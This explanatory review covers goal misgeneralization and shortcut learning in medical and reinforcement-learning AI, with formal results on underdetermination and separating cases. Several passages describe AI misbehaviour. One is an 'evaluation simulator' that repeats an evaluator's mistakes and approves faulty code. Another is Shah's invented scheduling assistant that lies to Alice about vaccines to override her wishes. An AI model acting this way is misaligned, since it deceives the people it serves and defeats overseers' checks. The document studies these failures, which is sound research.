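*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, links training on scans from several centres with smaller drops in performance at outside hospitals. In one study, the accuracy of a model developed with data from five hospitals fell by only about 1.2% on outside data. In another, computer-generated images of lesions raised the AUC on outside data from 0.836 to 0.933. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The review covers only a handful of studies and describes these observations as qualitative, so they suggest a pattern but don't establish its size.

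How much outside data help a hospital depends on how much data it already has. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, using records from many intensive care units. A hospital with very little data of its own does best to use a model trained elsewhere. With more data, it should refit that model to its own patients. Once it has plenty, the outside data no longer help.

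### When added data make a system worse

Data from more sources can also do harm. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four public collections of chest X-rays, each with at least 100,000 images. They trained models to detect one condition at a time, first on a single collection and then on that collection plus another. They tested both versions on new images from the two collections, so the added data came from a source included in the test. They made 108 comparisons, covering nine conditions and the 12 ways to choose a starting collection and an added one.

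Compton and colleagues divided the test images into four groups, the sick and the healthy patients from each collection, and measured accuracy in whichever group the model handled worst. This matters because a model can have high average accuracy while missing most of the sick patients in one hospital. In 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), the added data lowered this worst-group accuracy. When the researchers kept the total number of images constant, the share rose to 51%, which suggests that part of the benefit in the other cases came from having more images.

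The cause was usually a misleading correlation that appeared only when two collections were combined. Pneumonia appears in 6.82% of the images in a collection called MIMIC and 1.31% of those in a collection called NIH. In a combined data set, an image from MIMIC is about five times as likely to show pneumonia, so a model can reduce its average error by recognising where an image comes from. This is easy to do, as a network could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy from the central 8 by 8 pixels of an image.

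A model that relies on this shortcut gets better at the cases that fit it, such as healthy patients from NIH, and worse at those that do not, such as NIH patients who have pneumonia. This pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 comparisons where performance had fallen. Like the proxy goals in games, the shortcut earns a good score in training but is not what the designers wanted.

Compton and colleagues' finding is consistent with earlier work in which X-rays from two hospitals improved average accuracy, because average accuracy can rise while accuracy for the worst group falls. Extra data almost always helped with detecting an enlarged heart, which is relatively easy to see, but rarely helped with pneumonia, which is harder to see. Compton and colleagues suggest that a model may rely more on which hospital an X-ray came from when the disease is hard to detect. Discarding healthy images until both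 collections had the same share of disease usually fixed the problem, but in 14 of the 47 cases a single collection was still at least as good.

Compton and colleagues deliberately kept the training method the same throughout, and they acknowledge that tuning it for the combined data might give better results. They studied only X-rays, but Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) found a similar problem in patient records. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, they trained models to predict which intensive care patients would die, using 1,500 training cases from each of 12 American hospitals. When they added a second hospital's data, the AUC on the first hospital's patients rose by up to 0.08, but in one case it fell by 0.01.

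Which hospitals the data came from mattered more than the number of cases. For hospital 199, a simple model trained only on local data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Shen and colleagues measured similarity by training a second model to guess which hospital a record came from. They counted two hospitals as more different if the model could tell them apart more easily.

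Shen and colleagues also tried simpler comparisons that a regulator might make, such as the patients' age, sex and race and the death rates of each group. Although the share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53% across the 12 hospitals, none of these comparisons significantly predicted how well a model would transfer. This is a problem for any test of representativeness that relies mainly on demographic tables. Such tables can still help find missing groups, but they may not show whether data from one place will help in another.

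The evidence against adding dissimilar data is mixed. When Shen and colleagues used a neural network, adding data from even the three least similar hospitals slightly improved predictions for hospital 443. Results for the worst-off groups were erratic, probably because the groups were small. With data from the three most similar hospitals, worst-group accuracy rose from 0.583 to 0.833 at hospital 443 but fell from 0.750 to 0.500 at hospital 199.

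The way people collect data can create a misleading correlation even before they combine sources. Duroux and colleagues discarded all the measurements from one workstation because its staff had grown the microbes differently and most of its samples were resistant to drugs. If they had kept those measurements, their model might have learned to associate the growing method with resistance. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk in doctors' notes. Suppose one hospital contributes notes that its staff chose because they mention drug abuse, while another contributes ordinary notes. A model may learn that the first hospital's writing style indicates drug abuse, and it will then overestimate how common drug abuse is there once the hospital starts sending ordinary notes too.

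Tan and colleagues tested how much damage such a change does. They took three text datasets, on drug abuse, hospital deaths and hate speech, and split each by its source. In training, the outcome that the model had to detect appeared in about 80% of the texts from one source and 20% of those from the other. In the test, they swapped the two figures, which changed how outcomes were paired with sources. Each source and each outcome still made up half of the data, so checking the sources alone or the outcomes alone would have found no difference between training and test.

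Average worst-group accuracy under this shift was 0.57. For deaths in hospital it was 0.37, worse than tossing a coin. When the researchers discarded examples until the outcome was equally common in both sources, the average rose to 0.65. The best of the more elaborate training methods they tried averaged 0.62, and most stayed within 0.02 of ordinary training. Accuracy in the original conditions did not reliably predict accuracy after the swap, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data could not have known which version of a model would remain accurate.

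The shifts in this experiment were artificial, and Tan and colleagues examined only two sources and two outcomes at a time. They recommend that developers look for such correlations before collecting data and test the finished system on data in which the correlations are weaker or reversed.

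## Why can representative, error-free data leave the goal undecided?

Rebalancing the data usually helped the X-ray models, whose training data included some patients who did not fit the hospital shortcut. Rebalancing cannot help when every training example is consistent with the wrong goal. The data may then be accurate, plentiful and representative of the conditions they came from, yet nothing in them favors the goal the designers intended over the wrong one.

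### Two goals with the same best choices

Suppose that on every call in the ambulance service's records, the hospital with the shortest drive was also the one that could treat the patient soonest. The records then fit two goals, minimizing the drive and minimizing the time to treatment. The table compares these goals in four situations, with invented times in minutes.

| Situation | In the records? | Hospital A (drive + wait) | Hospital B (drive + wait) | Best choice for "treated soonest" | Best choice for "shortest drive" |
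|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Yes | 8 + 5 = 13 | 20 + 5 = 25 | A | A |
| Snow on the road to A | Yes | 30 + 5 = 35 | 20 + 5 = 25 | B | B |
| Busy evening at both | Yes | 8 + 15 = 23 | 20 + 15 = 35 | A | A |
| Winter surge at A | No | 8 + 120 = 128 | 20 + 5 = 25 | B | A |

The records cover ordinary days, snow and busy evenings, and a system with either goal chooses correctly in all three. The labels are right, and the mix of situations may match the region's history exactly. Another 200,000 such records would make the system better at allowing for snow, which it must do under either goal, but they would not favour one goal over the other. Only a case where the two goals lead to different choices, such as the surge, can do that. How many such cases training needs when they are rare is a separate question.

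Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. Shah and colleagues give an example in which an assistant learns from Alice's past choices how to book flights for her. The assistant assumes that Alice scores each flight by multiplying its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night (1 or 0) by a weight for each and adding the results, and that she takes the flight with the highest score. Her true weights are −1 for price, −5 for stops and −3 for flying at night, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all.

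On one occasion Alice could choose a non-stop night flight at a price of 7, a one-stop night flight at 4 or a one-stop day flight at 8. By her own weights these score −10, −12 and −13, so she takes the non-stop flight. An assistant that had learned weights of 1 for price, −5 for stops and 2 for night flights would score them 9, 1 and 3 and predict the same choice, even though those weights imply that Alice likes paying more and flying at night. Her other recorded choice also fits both sets of weights.

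Now suppose the airline offers two non-stop flights, a day flight priced at 3 and a night flight priced at 9. With Alice's weights, the flights score −3 and −12. With the assistant's weights, they score 3 and 11, so it books the expensive night flight. The records contained no errors, but Alice had never had to choose between two non-stop flights, so her dislike of stops had outweighed everything else in her past choices.

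Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If the assistant doubled all of Alice's true weights, it would still book the flights she wants. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward from observed behaviour. Researchers in that field distinguish rewards that differ in their numbers but always produce the same behaviour, such as the doubled weights, from rewards that would produce different behaviour in some situation nobody has observed. Only the second kind of ambiguity can cause goal misgeneralization.

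### The formal argument

Friedl and colleagues prove a general version. They describe an environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are variables, such as the snow or the waiting times, and whose arrows show which variables influence which. Special nodes represent the agent's decisions and its score. Longer waits at hospital A would be a distribution shift because they change how one variable behaves. S is the set of conditions available for training, and U is the objective that the developers train on.

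Their Definition 7 describes goal-environment ambiguity. An environment is ambiguous between U and another objective, U′, if exactly the same policies are best for both in every condition in S. The situations in the ambulance records are an example. U′ diverges substantially from U if, in some condition, every policy that is best for U′ does very badly by U. In the surge, choosing the shortest drive delays the patient by 103 minutes. Definition 9, their strict version of goal misgeneralization, describes an agent that is optimal for U throughout S but optimal for a conflicting U′ in new conditions.

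By Lemma 1, a training strategy may produce an agent that misgeneralizes its goal if the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent U′ and if the strategy may produce any agent that is optimal for U in the training conditions.

The proof considers an agent that pursues U′ perfectly in all conditions. Because of the ambiguity, everything the agent does in S is also optimal for U, so the training strategy may produce it. Because U′ diverges from U, the agent does very badly by U in some condition. That condition must lie outside S, since the agent is optimal for U everywhere inside S.

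The proof doesn't depend on how many examples the developers collect from S or how closely the proportions match the world. The lemma's conclusion therefore still holds if a developer improves the data without adding a new kind of condition. Adding one condition in which the two goals call for different behaviour removes the ambiguity between them, though other goals may still fit.

The lemma depends on the word "may". In the formal definition, a training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The result is therefore partly about what developers can rule out, and it assigns no probability to the bad outcome.

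### What removing errors achieves

So far the labels have all been right, which Article 10's duty to remove errors is meant to ensure. But every label has a source, such as a doctor, a reviewer or another program. Friedl and colleagues include this source in their model and call it the evaluator. The evaluator observes some of the facts, forms a best guess at the right answer, and rewards the agent for matching that guess.

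They study honesty in systems that answer questions. They ask whether training produces a system that gives the answer it considers most likely to be true, or an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer the evaluator would consider true. Two of their theorems are useful for testing the duty to remove errors.

Theorem 5.1 concerns evaluator mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can observe, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the answer most likely to be true. If the evaluator makes such mistakes, every agent that is optimal in training is an evaluation simulator. The reward goes to answers that match the evaluator's, so the best policy repeats the evaluator's mistakes. Greater capability does not prevent this, because a more capable agent predicts the mistakes better. If the mistakes are random noise,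 honesty may still be the best policy.

How the errors are distributed matters more than the overall error rate. Of the ambulance service's 200,000 calls, 2,000 are labeled with the wrong hospital. If the mistakes are scattered at random, about 99% of the labels are right in every kind of call, and a system that names the quickest hospital scores best. If instead all 2,000 mistakes are among the 3,000 night calls from one district, where a reviewer usually forgot that a bridge closes after dark, a system that answers those calls correctly matches 1,000 labels, and one that reproduces the reviewer's error matches 2,000. In both cases 1% of the labels are wrong, but training rewards the wrong answer only in the second.

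The theorem therefore supports the duty to remove errors, and it suggests that providers should look for patterned errors before scattered ones. Article 10(3) does not distinguish between the two kinds, although providers may find some patterned errors through their separate duty to examine data for bias.

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training conditions but would make some in at least one other condition. Even with this error-free data, a training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are optimal in training may produce the evaluation simulator. This follows from Lemma 1, with "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator would say" as the two goals.

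Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and every label is right. A system that learned to detect faults and one that learned to predict the engineer's verdict would both score perfectly in training. When later code contains faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, the first system would report them and the second would approve the code.

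Cleaning the data cannot separate these two goals, because the truth and the evaluator's verdict always agree in perfectly clean data. To tell the goals apart, developers would need examples that the evaluator would have got wrong, with correct labels from a better source. An ambulance service could sometimes get these by using hospital records of when treatment began instead of a reviewer's judgment. Friedl and colleagues compare such improvements to the telescope that let astronomers see Neptune, which they had only inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. But they doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact of interest directly.

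The theorems assume that agents are optimal, that the questions ask for the value of some variable, and that the developers and the agent share the same set of variables. Theorem 5.1 also requires that the agent's answer affect nothing else that influences its score, and even then it holds only for almost all environments. The impossibility result covers only training strategies that depend on the agent's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings. Shah and colleagues list such methods among the possible ways to select models that give good answers for good reasons.

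### Conditions that never varied

The missing row in the ambulance table describes an ordinary event that a careful provider might think of. Other conditions are harder to notice because they never changed while anyone was gathering data. Shah and colleagues call these "fixed" features. Their examples include the absence of a major world war, cheap and plentiful clean water in developed countries, and the fact that quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones.

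The main illustration is an imaginary assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice usually met her friends for dinner in restaurants, so the goals "arrange meetings where Alice prefers" and "arrange meetings in restaurants" led to the same bookings. When the pandemic arrives, she wants video calls. The assistant knows this but still offers her a restaurant table. When she objects that she might fall ill, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the virus. It is still good at booking and persuasion, but it uses those skills against her wishes.

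The story is invented, and nobody has documented a scheduling system that behaved this way. It is still useful because the assistant's developers could have had a record of every meeting Alice arranged before 2020, with every preference noted correctly. No sample could represent her past better, but a sample represents only the population it comes from, and none of those meetings took place during a pandemic.

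An ambulance service with little data on rare floods could borrow another region's records. But if a feature has never varied anywhere, there are no records of it changing, so the developers would have to think of the change and then simulate it.

Shah and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a feature was almost fixed. In a simple grid world, an agent earned a point for each apple it collected and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. The best policy was to collect shields while monsters were around and apples once they were gone. One agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples than it could have.

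The training feedback rewarded this agent for picking up apples and never for picking up shields. The agent still learned to prefer shields, because that preference worked well as long as monsters were present. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps, long enough to experience a world without monsters, behaved almost identically to one trained on the full 200. So letting the presence of monsters vary solved the problem, but the researchers had built the world themselves and knew which feature to vary.

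Shah and colleagues think the central difficulty with diverse data is that developers have to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity before release, which they often fail to do even for simple image classifiers. They also speculate that when many powerful AI systems are in use, a change in one feature that was fixed in training might make a few of them fail, which would push the world further from the training conditions and cause others to fail. They call for studies that estimate what fraction of fixed features lead to goal misgeneralization when they change.

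### What decides between the goals that fit

Training produces one particular system, even when the data fit several goals. Which system it produces depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers a network starts with, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and there must be a proxy goal that fails in new situations. They consider both easy to meet, since almost every real problem requires varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. Whether the failure occurs would then depend mostly on inductive bias.

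Some researchers expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because the proxy relies on simpler features or is rewarded more often. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about things like food and love.

In a game with keys and chests, collecting keys was a proxy that came up more often than the reward. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the scarce item. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already held.

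Langosco and colleagues tested how an agent chooses when position favours neither goal. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem, so it could match the colour or the shape but not both. The agent occasionally got stuck, but it usually went to the gem. It did so 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases in which it had to pass through the red line to get there.

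*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) tested whether such agents generalize by colour, as they seem to, by training over 1,000 agents and evaluating them on more than 10 million episodes. The original agent saw only a shrunken image of the maze, in which the lines vanished about half of the time and the gems about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible and the colours were pure.

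In this maze, the researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The runs differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values and the mazes it trains on. Most of the agents remained competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original test, although several had no preference. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

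Suppose an agent is trained to reach a yellow line, then has to choose between a green line and a yellow gem. One explanation for its choice is that it receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both. An agent that relies on the red grid has trouble detecting the green line and goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect the green line and tends to choose it. Both grids work equally well on the training data, so the data don't determine which one an agent learns to use.

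To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on a plain black background and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly. The strength of an agent's preference for green over red accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. They had expected a closer relationship, and one agent seemed to care about shape, since it chose either line over the gem. The apparent preference for colour was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of colour channel, which a different random seed could change.

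Among 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Two developers with identical, flawless data could therefore end up with systems that pursue different goals, and a developer who retrained a system after testing it could not assume that the test results still applied. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn meaningful generalizations, and they expect more complex agents to have real preferences between colour and shape.

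Brown and Young found the opposite tendency in their 108 maze agents, which also learned from images and used the same learning algorithm as the agents in the yellow-gem test. On average, the training object's shape influenced their later choices more than its colour did, but this varied between agents. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature.

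The two sets of results are hard to compare exactly because the mazes, images and networks differed. But they show that a network's preference for shape or colour can reverse between two versions of what looks like the same task. A developer trying to predict the bias in a particular system therefore can't rely on the preference seen in a different maze.

### Earlier training and its order

Most of Brown and Young's agents trained in two stages, first on one goal object and then another. Goals from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained only on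 a red cross.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value and an object's value is roughly the sum of its features' values. Training raises the value of the goal object until it reaches a set level, and features the network learns faster take a larger share of the increase. In an invented example, the level is 8, crosses gain value three times as fast as red, and red gains value three times as fast as diamonds. Training on a red cross alone gives cross a value of 6 and red a value of 2. Training on a red diamond alone gives red 6 and diamond 2.

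If the agent trains on a red cross after the red diamond, the red cross already has a value of 6 because it is red. Only 2 remain to be added, of which 1.5 go to cross and 0.5 to red. If the agent trains in the reverse order, cross reaches 6 in the first stage and stays there. Its value for crosses is then four times as high as in the first order, but an inspector would find no difference in the training data, because both data sets contain the same two objects.

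In the experiments, the order of the training stages had a strong effect only when the two goals shared a feature, and it explained little of the overall variation. The full model, which predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, identified the preferred object in 87.7% of the clear-cut pairs. Accuracy was 87.1% for a version that ignored the order and 77.3% for one that ignored everything except the last stage. An agent's earlier training therefore matters considerably, but the order usually matters much less.

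These results come from one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one random seed per agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed alone can change an agent's preference, so patterns that hold on average across many agents are more reliable than any single agent's result.

### A possible failure and a likely one

The obvious objection to the underdetermination argument is that it shows only that a bad outcome is possible, not how likely it is. Lemma 1 and Theorem 5.2 establish this possibility when the training strategy could produce any agent that does well in training, but real training does not pick at random from all such agents. For any finite data set, countless functions fit every example and give absurd answers elsewhere, yet trained networks commonly do well on new examples of the same kind. The number of wrong goals that fit the data therefore does not give the probability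 of learning one.

Shah and colleagues accept this point. Their account does not predict whether training will produce the intended goal or a different one, and they expect inductive bias to make one of them much more likely in practice. If the bias favours the intended goal, representative data could be enough in most cases, though no theorem guarantees it.

The reply is right that the theorems are not forecasts, but it gives developers no reason for confidence. They would need to know that the bias favours the goal they intend, and they cannot learn that from the data. Two companies could train agents on the same yellow lines, with identical mazes and rewards, one because it wants lines and the other because it wants yellow things. The bias would suit at most one of the companies, and for the other, the same behaviour would be goal misgeneralization.

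A bias could still favour what people usually want. People don't build dispatch systems for the sake of short drives, and a system with enough background knowledge might reflect that. This is one reason to ask whether the very broad training of language models makes a difference. But a preference for simple solutions would favour "shortest drive", which requires the system to compare one number per hospital, over "treated soonest", which requires it to add two numbers for each hospital first. Langosco and colleagues expect this pattern, in which the proxy is easier to learn than the goal it replaces.

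Developers could also, as Shah and colleagues suggest, train a system to keep track of all the solutions that fit the data and defer to a human when those solutions disagree. One way to do this is to train several models. In the winter surge, a dispatcher would then decide whenever one model chose hospital A and another chose B. The method is expensive, and it can be too cautious if it requires unanimity. If it instead averages the models, the result can depend heavily on how much weight each solution gets at the start. It also works only if the models differ, because if the same bias leads all of them to "shortest drive", they will agree on the wrong hospital.

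Measuring the bias may be the most promising alternative. Brown and Young fitted their model using only agents that had trained on one goal, then used it to predict the preferences of agents that had trained on two. Its prediction error was about half that of a baseline that treated every outcome as equally likely. They could do this because their agents were small enough to train hundreds of them and they had chosen in advance which features to vary. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider such experiments infeasible on the largest AI models.

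## How many separating cases does training need?

In CoinRun, a level with the coin away from the right-hand end is a separating case, because an agent that has learned to get the coin behaves differently there from one that has learned to reach the end. Rare cases like this can fail to influence a system because the training data happens to contain none of them, or because it contains so few that the system can get them all wrong and still score almost perfectly. Collecting more data with the same mix reduces the first problem but does much less to solve the second, which depends mainly on the share of separating cases in the data.

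### The chance that a sample contains none

Suppose a fraction p of the situations a system could meet are separating cases, and a developer draws n situations independently at random as training data. Each draw has a 1 − p chance of not being a separating case, so the chance that none of the n is a separating case is (1 − p)^n.

If 1 in 10,000 cases is a separating case, a representative sample of 10,000 cases contains one on average, but the chance that it contains none is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%.

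When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn), so the chance of having no separating cases depends only on pn, the expected number of them. That chance falls below 5% when pn is about 3, which here means 30,000 situations. With 100,000 situations, it is less than 1 in 20,000. If p is zero in the conditions the data come from, the chance stays at 100% however large n is. This is the exact ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues describe in their lemma.

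By this formula, the ambulance service's 200,000 records look sufficient. Suppose that over the long run 1 call in 10,000 is a surge call, in which the nearest hospital is overwhelmed and another would treat the patient sooner. The records should then contain about 20 surge calls, and the chance that they contain none is about 2 in a billion.

But surge calls arrive together, so they are not independent. Suppose the service takes 40,000 calls a year, so its records cover five years, and a surge happens about once in ten years and affects 40 calls. Surge calls still make up 1 call in 10,000 over the long run. Yet if each year has a one-in-ten chance of a surge, the chance that five years contain none is 0.9^5, or about 59%. For this purpose the sample is five years, and recording each call more carefully would not enlarge it. The service would need either 29 years of records, to bring the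 chance of missing every surge below 5%, or records from other regions whose surges happened at other times.

The calculation also needs a value for p, which differs for each proxy goal. Once somebody has thought of "send to the nearest" as a possible proxy, the service can estimate how often hospitals become overwhelmed. For a proxy that nobody has thought of, the service has no value for p.

### Why a few separating cases may not be enough

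If the data do contain some separating cases, a system that pursues the proxy goal will lose points on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this loss can be too small to matter. They score a system's behaviour in each situation from 0 to 1 according to the intended goal, and use four quantities:

- α is the share of separating cases in the training mix.
- β is their share in use, which is larger than α.
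- C is a measure of how much the proxy can cost. In every separating case, at least one way of pursuing the proxy goal perfectly scores more than C below the best possible score.
- ε is the training tolerance. Training produces some system whose average score on the training mix is within ε of the best possible average.

ε, which nobody chooses directly, represents the limits on developers' time and computing power. Developers can't train indefinitely, so training usually ends with a system that is nearly the best possible.

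Theorem 1 covers standard training, which aims to maximise the average score over a fixed mix of situations. If α is no larger than ε, the theorem guarantees that some system has an average training score within the tolerance but, in use, pursues the proxy goal perfectly and has an average score more than β × C below the best possible.

The proof constructs such a system. In ordinary situations, the system pursues the proxy goal perfectly. It loses nothing there, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues define an ordinary situation as one where every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal. In each separating case, the system pursues the proxy in a way that loses more than C, but never more than 1, since scores run from 0 to 1. Separating cases make up a share α of training, so the average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance if α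 is no larger than ε. In use, the system loses more than C in a share β of situations, so its average loss is more than β × C.

Suppose α is 0.001, ε is 0.01, β is 0.5 and C is 0.8. One training situation in a thousand is then a separating case, and pursuing the proxy in all of these cases lowers the average score by at most 0.001, a tenth of the 0.01 shortfall allowed in training. In use, half of the situations are separating cases, and the system falls short of the best possible average by more than 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If that best average were 0.95, the system would score below 0.55.

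The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many separating cases training needs. If a system that pursues the proxy loses L on average in each separating case, its average loss in training is α × L, and training rules it out only when α × L exceeds ε. If L is 0.8 and ε is 0.01, more than one in 80 training cases (0.0125) must be separating cases.

Even that share rules out only a system that follows the proxy in every separating case. Suppose the developer raises the share to 5%. A system that gets a quarter of the separating cases wrong loses 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.01 on average, so it is still within the tolerance. As the share rises further, the fraction of separating cases the system can get wrong while staying within the tolerance shrinks, but it never reaches zero.

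Theorem 1, like Friedl and colleagues' lemma, shows only that training could produce a system with the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of the theorem, so experiments are needed to find out how often training does produce such a system.

### What happened in games

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. Random placement in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of the usual 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher shares reduced it further. The other levels already varied widely in layout, obstacles and enemies, but this variety had taught the agents to play well without teaching them to pursue the coin.

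Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the 2% result as preventing the failure. That seems slightly too strong, because higher shares helped further. They also point out that the experiment included no smaller shares, so it doesn't show where the failure begins.

When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, they varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. Agents trained with the coin's position spread evenly over the last 20% of the level learned to collect it anywhere. The coin was never far from the end in training, but this modest variety was enough because it was a little way from the end in most of the training levels.

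The same approach worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues first trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. The agent learned to go to that corner and went there even when the cheese was somewhere else. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

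α × L may explain this result, although Langosco and colleagues do not offer this explanation. If the cheese is one or two squares from the corner, an agent that heads for the corner will often run into the cheese on the way or soon afterwards. Such mazes are common in the training data, so α is large, but L is small because the agent loses little by following the proxy in each of them. The agent loses a lot only when the cheese is far from the corner, which never happens if training places the cheese only in a small region around the corner.

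In the monster game, the separating cases were moments when no monsters were left, since only then did an agent that always preferred shields to apples do worse than one with the intended goal. Agents trained only on 25-step episodes saw few such moments, if any, in at least 3 billion steps. If even one step in a thousand had been free of monsters, they would have seen at least 3 million such steps. Episodes of 100 steps contained enough of these moments to fix the problem. Shah and colleagues found that the 25-step agents' behavior fell between the two goals, since they did not always prefer shields to apples.

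The most systematic evidence comes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who built three small maze games and varied the share of separating levels in each from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They also trained with no separating levels and with only separating levels. They tested each agent on 256 new levels, nearly all of them separating. The last column of the table gives the approximate share at which ordinary training, which samples levels from a fixed mix, stopped producing the wrong goal.

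| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Separating level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | The cheese is not in the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | The cheese and the dish are in different places | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

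The agents that failed still had their skills. They scored well on ordinary levels, and on separating levels they did well at the proxy goal, for instance by going straight to the corner.

These agents had also seen plenty of separating levels. In the two cheese games, each agent trained for 200 million steps, which the reported settings imply was about 1.5 million levels. When 1% of the levels in Cheese in the Corner were separating, an agent met about 15,000 mazes in which going to the corner was wrong. The chance of a sample with no separating cases was effectively zero, and the agents still learned to go to the corner.

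Too many separating cases can also hurt performance on ordinary ones. In Keys and Chests, agents trained only on levels with many keys did worse on levels with few keys, which they had never seen. Training needs enough separating cases to affect what the system learns, but it also needs the ordinary cases from which the system learns its skills.

### What moves the threshold

The shares in the table depend partly on how long the researchers trained the agents. When 0.1% of the levels in Cheese on a Dish were separating, agents pursued the wrong goal after 200 million steps but gradually stopped doing so with further training. This fits Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce the tolerance ε. Further training helped less as the share fell, and 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still did worse than 200 million steps of most methods that actively look for difficult levels.

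The result also depends on how the agent sees the game. Agents in Cheese on a Dish receive each maze as a stack of grids, with one marking the walls, another the mouse and another the cheese. To make the failure clearer, Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish on six identical grids, which slightly biased training towards the dish. When they marked the dish on only one grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few separating levels. Adding more grids made it much more likely to fail. The figure of about 1% therefore applies only to the strength of bias the researchers chose.

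The thresholds are also less sharp than a single figure makes them seem. For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers tested one agent from each training condition in 122 versions of the same maze, which differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents that had trained with more separating levels generally found the cheese in more positions. Some agents failed in certain positions although they did well in others. A training tolerance allows this kind of partial failure, and an average score could easily hide it.

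These percentages cannot serve as a standard for real data, because they come from small mazes and simple video games where the researchers already knew the proxy goal. Even within one paper, they differ by a factor of ten. If an ambulance service found that 2% of its records were surge calls, it could not conclude that its system had learned to get patients treated soonest. A share of 0.1% would not prove that the system had failed to learn this, since its inductive bias might favour the intended goal from the start.

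All of these results assume that the feedback in separating cases is correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that in practice the reward may be wrong in these unusual cases. If the reviewer who labels the ambulance records names the nearest hospital out of habit, even during a surge, adding more surge calls will reinforce the proxy.

Errors elsewhere in the data can also make separating cases harder to see. Suppose the service's 2,000 wrong labels are scattered at random, and 20 of its correctly labeled records are surge calls. A system that sends every patient to the nearest hospital then scores only 0.01 percentage points below the best possible system, so a developer who looks at the overall score would hardly notice the difference. Removing the random errors would make the surge calls easier to find, which is a point in favour of Article 10's duty to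 remove errors. But 20 calls in 200,000 might still be too few to change what the system learns.

### Good averages and rare failures

The best argument for representative data is that they protect average performance, whatever goal the system has learned. If the mix of situations in use is the same as in training, a system whose average score in training is within ε of the best possible is also within ε of it in use, because its average score is the same in both. The loss in Theorem 1 is large only because β is larger than α. If both are 0.001 and the system loses 0.8 in each separating case, its average loss in use is 0.0008.

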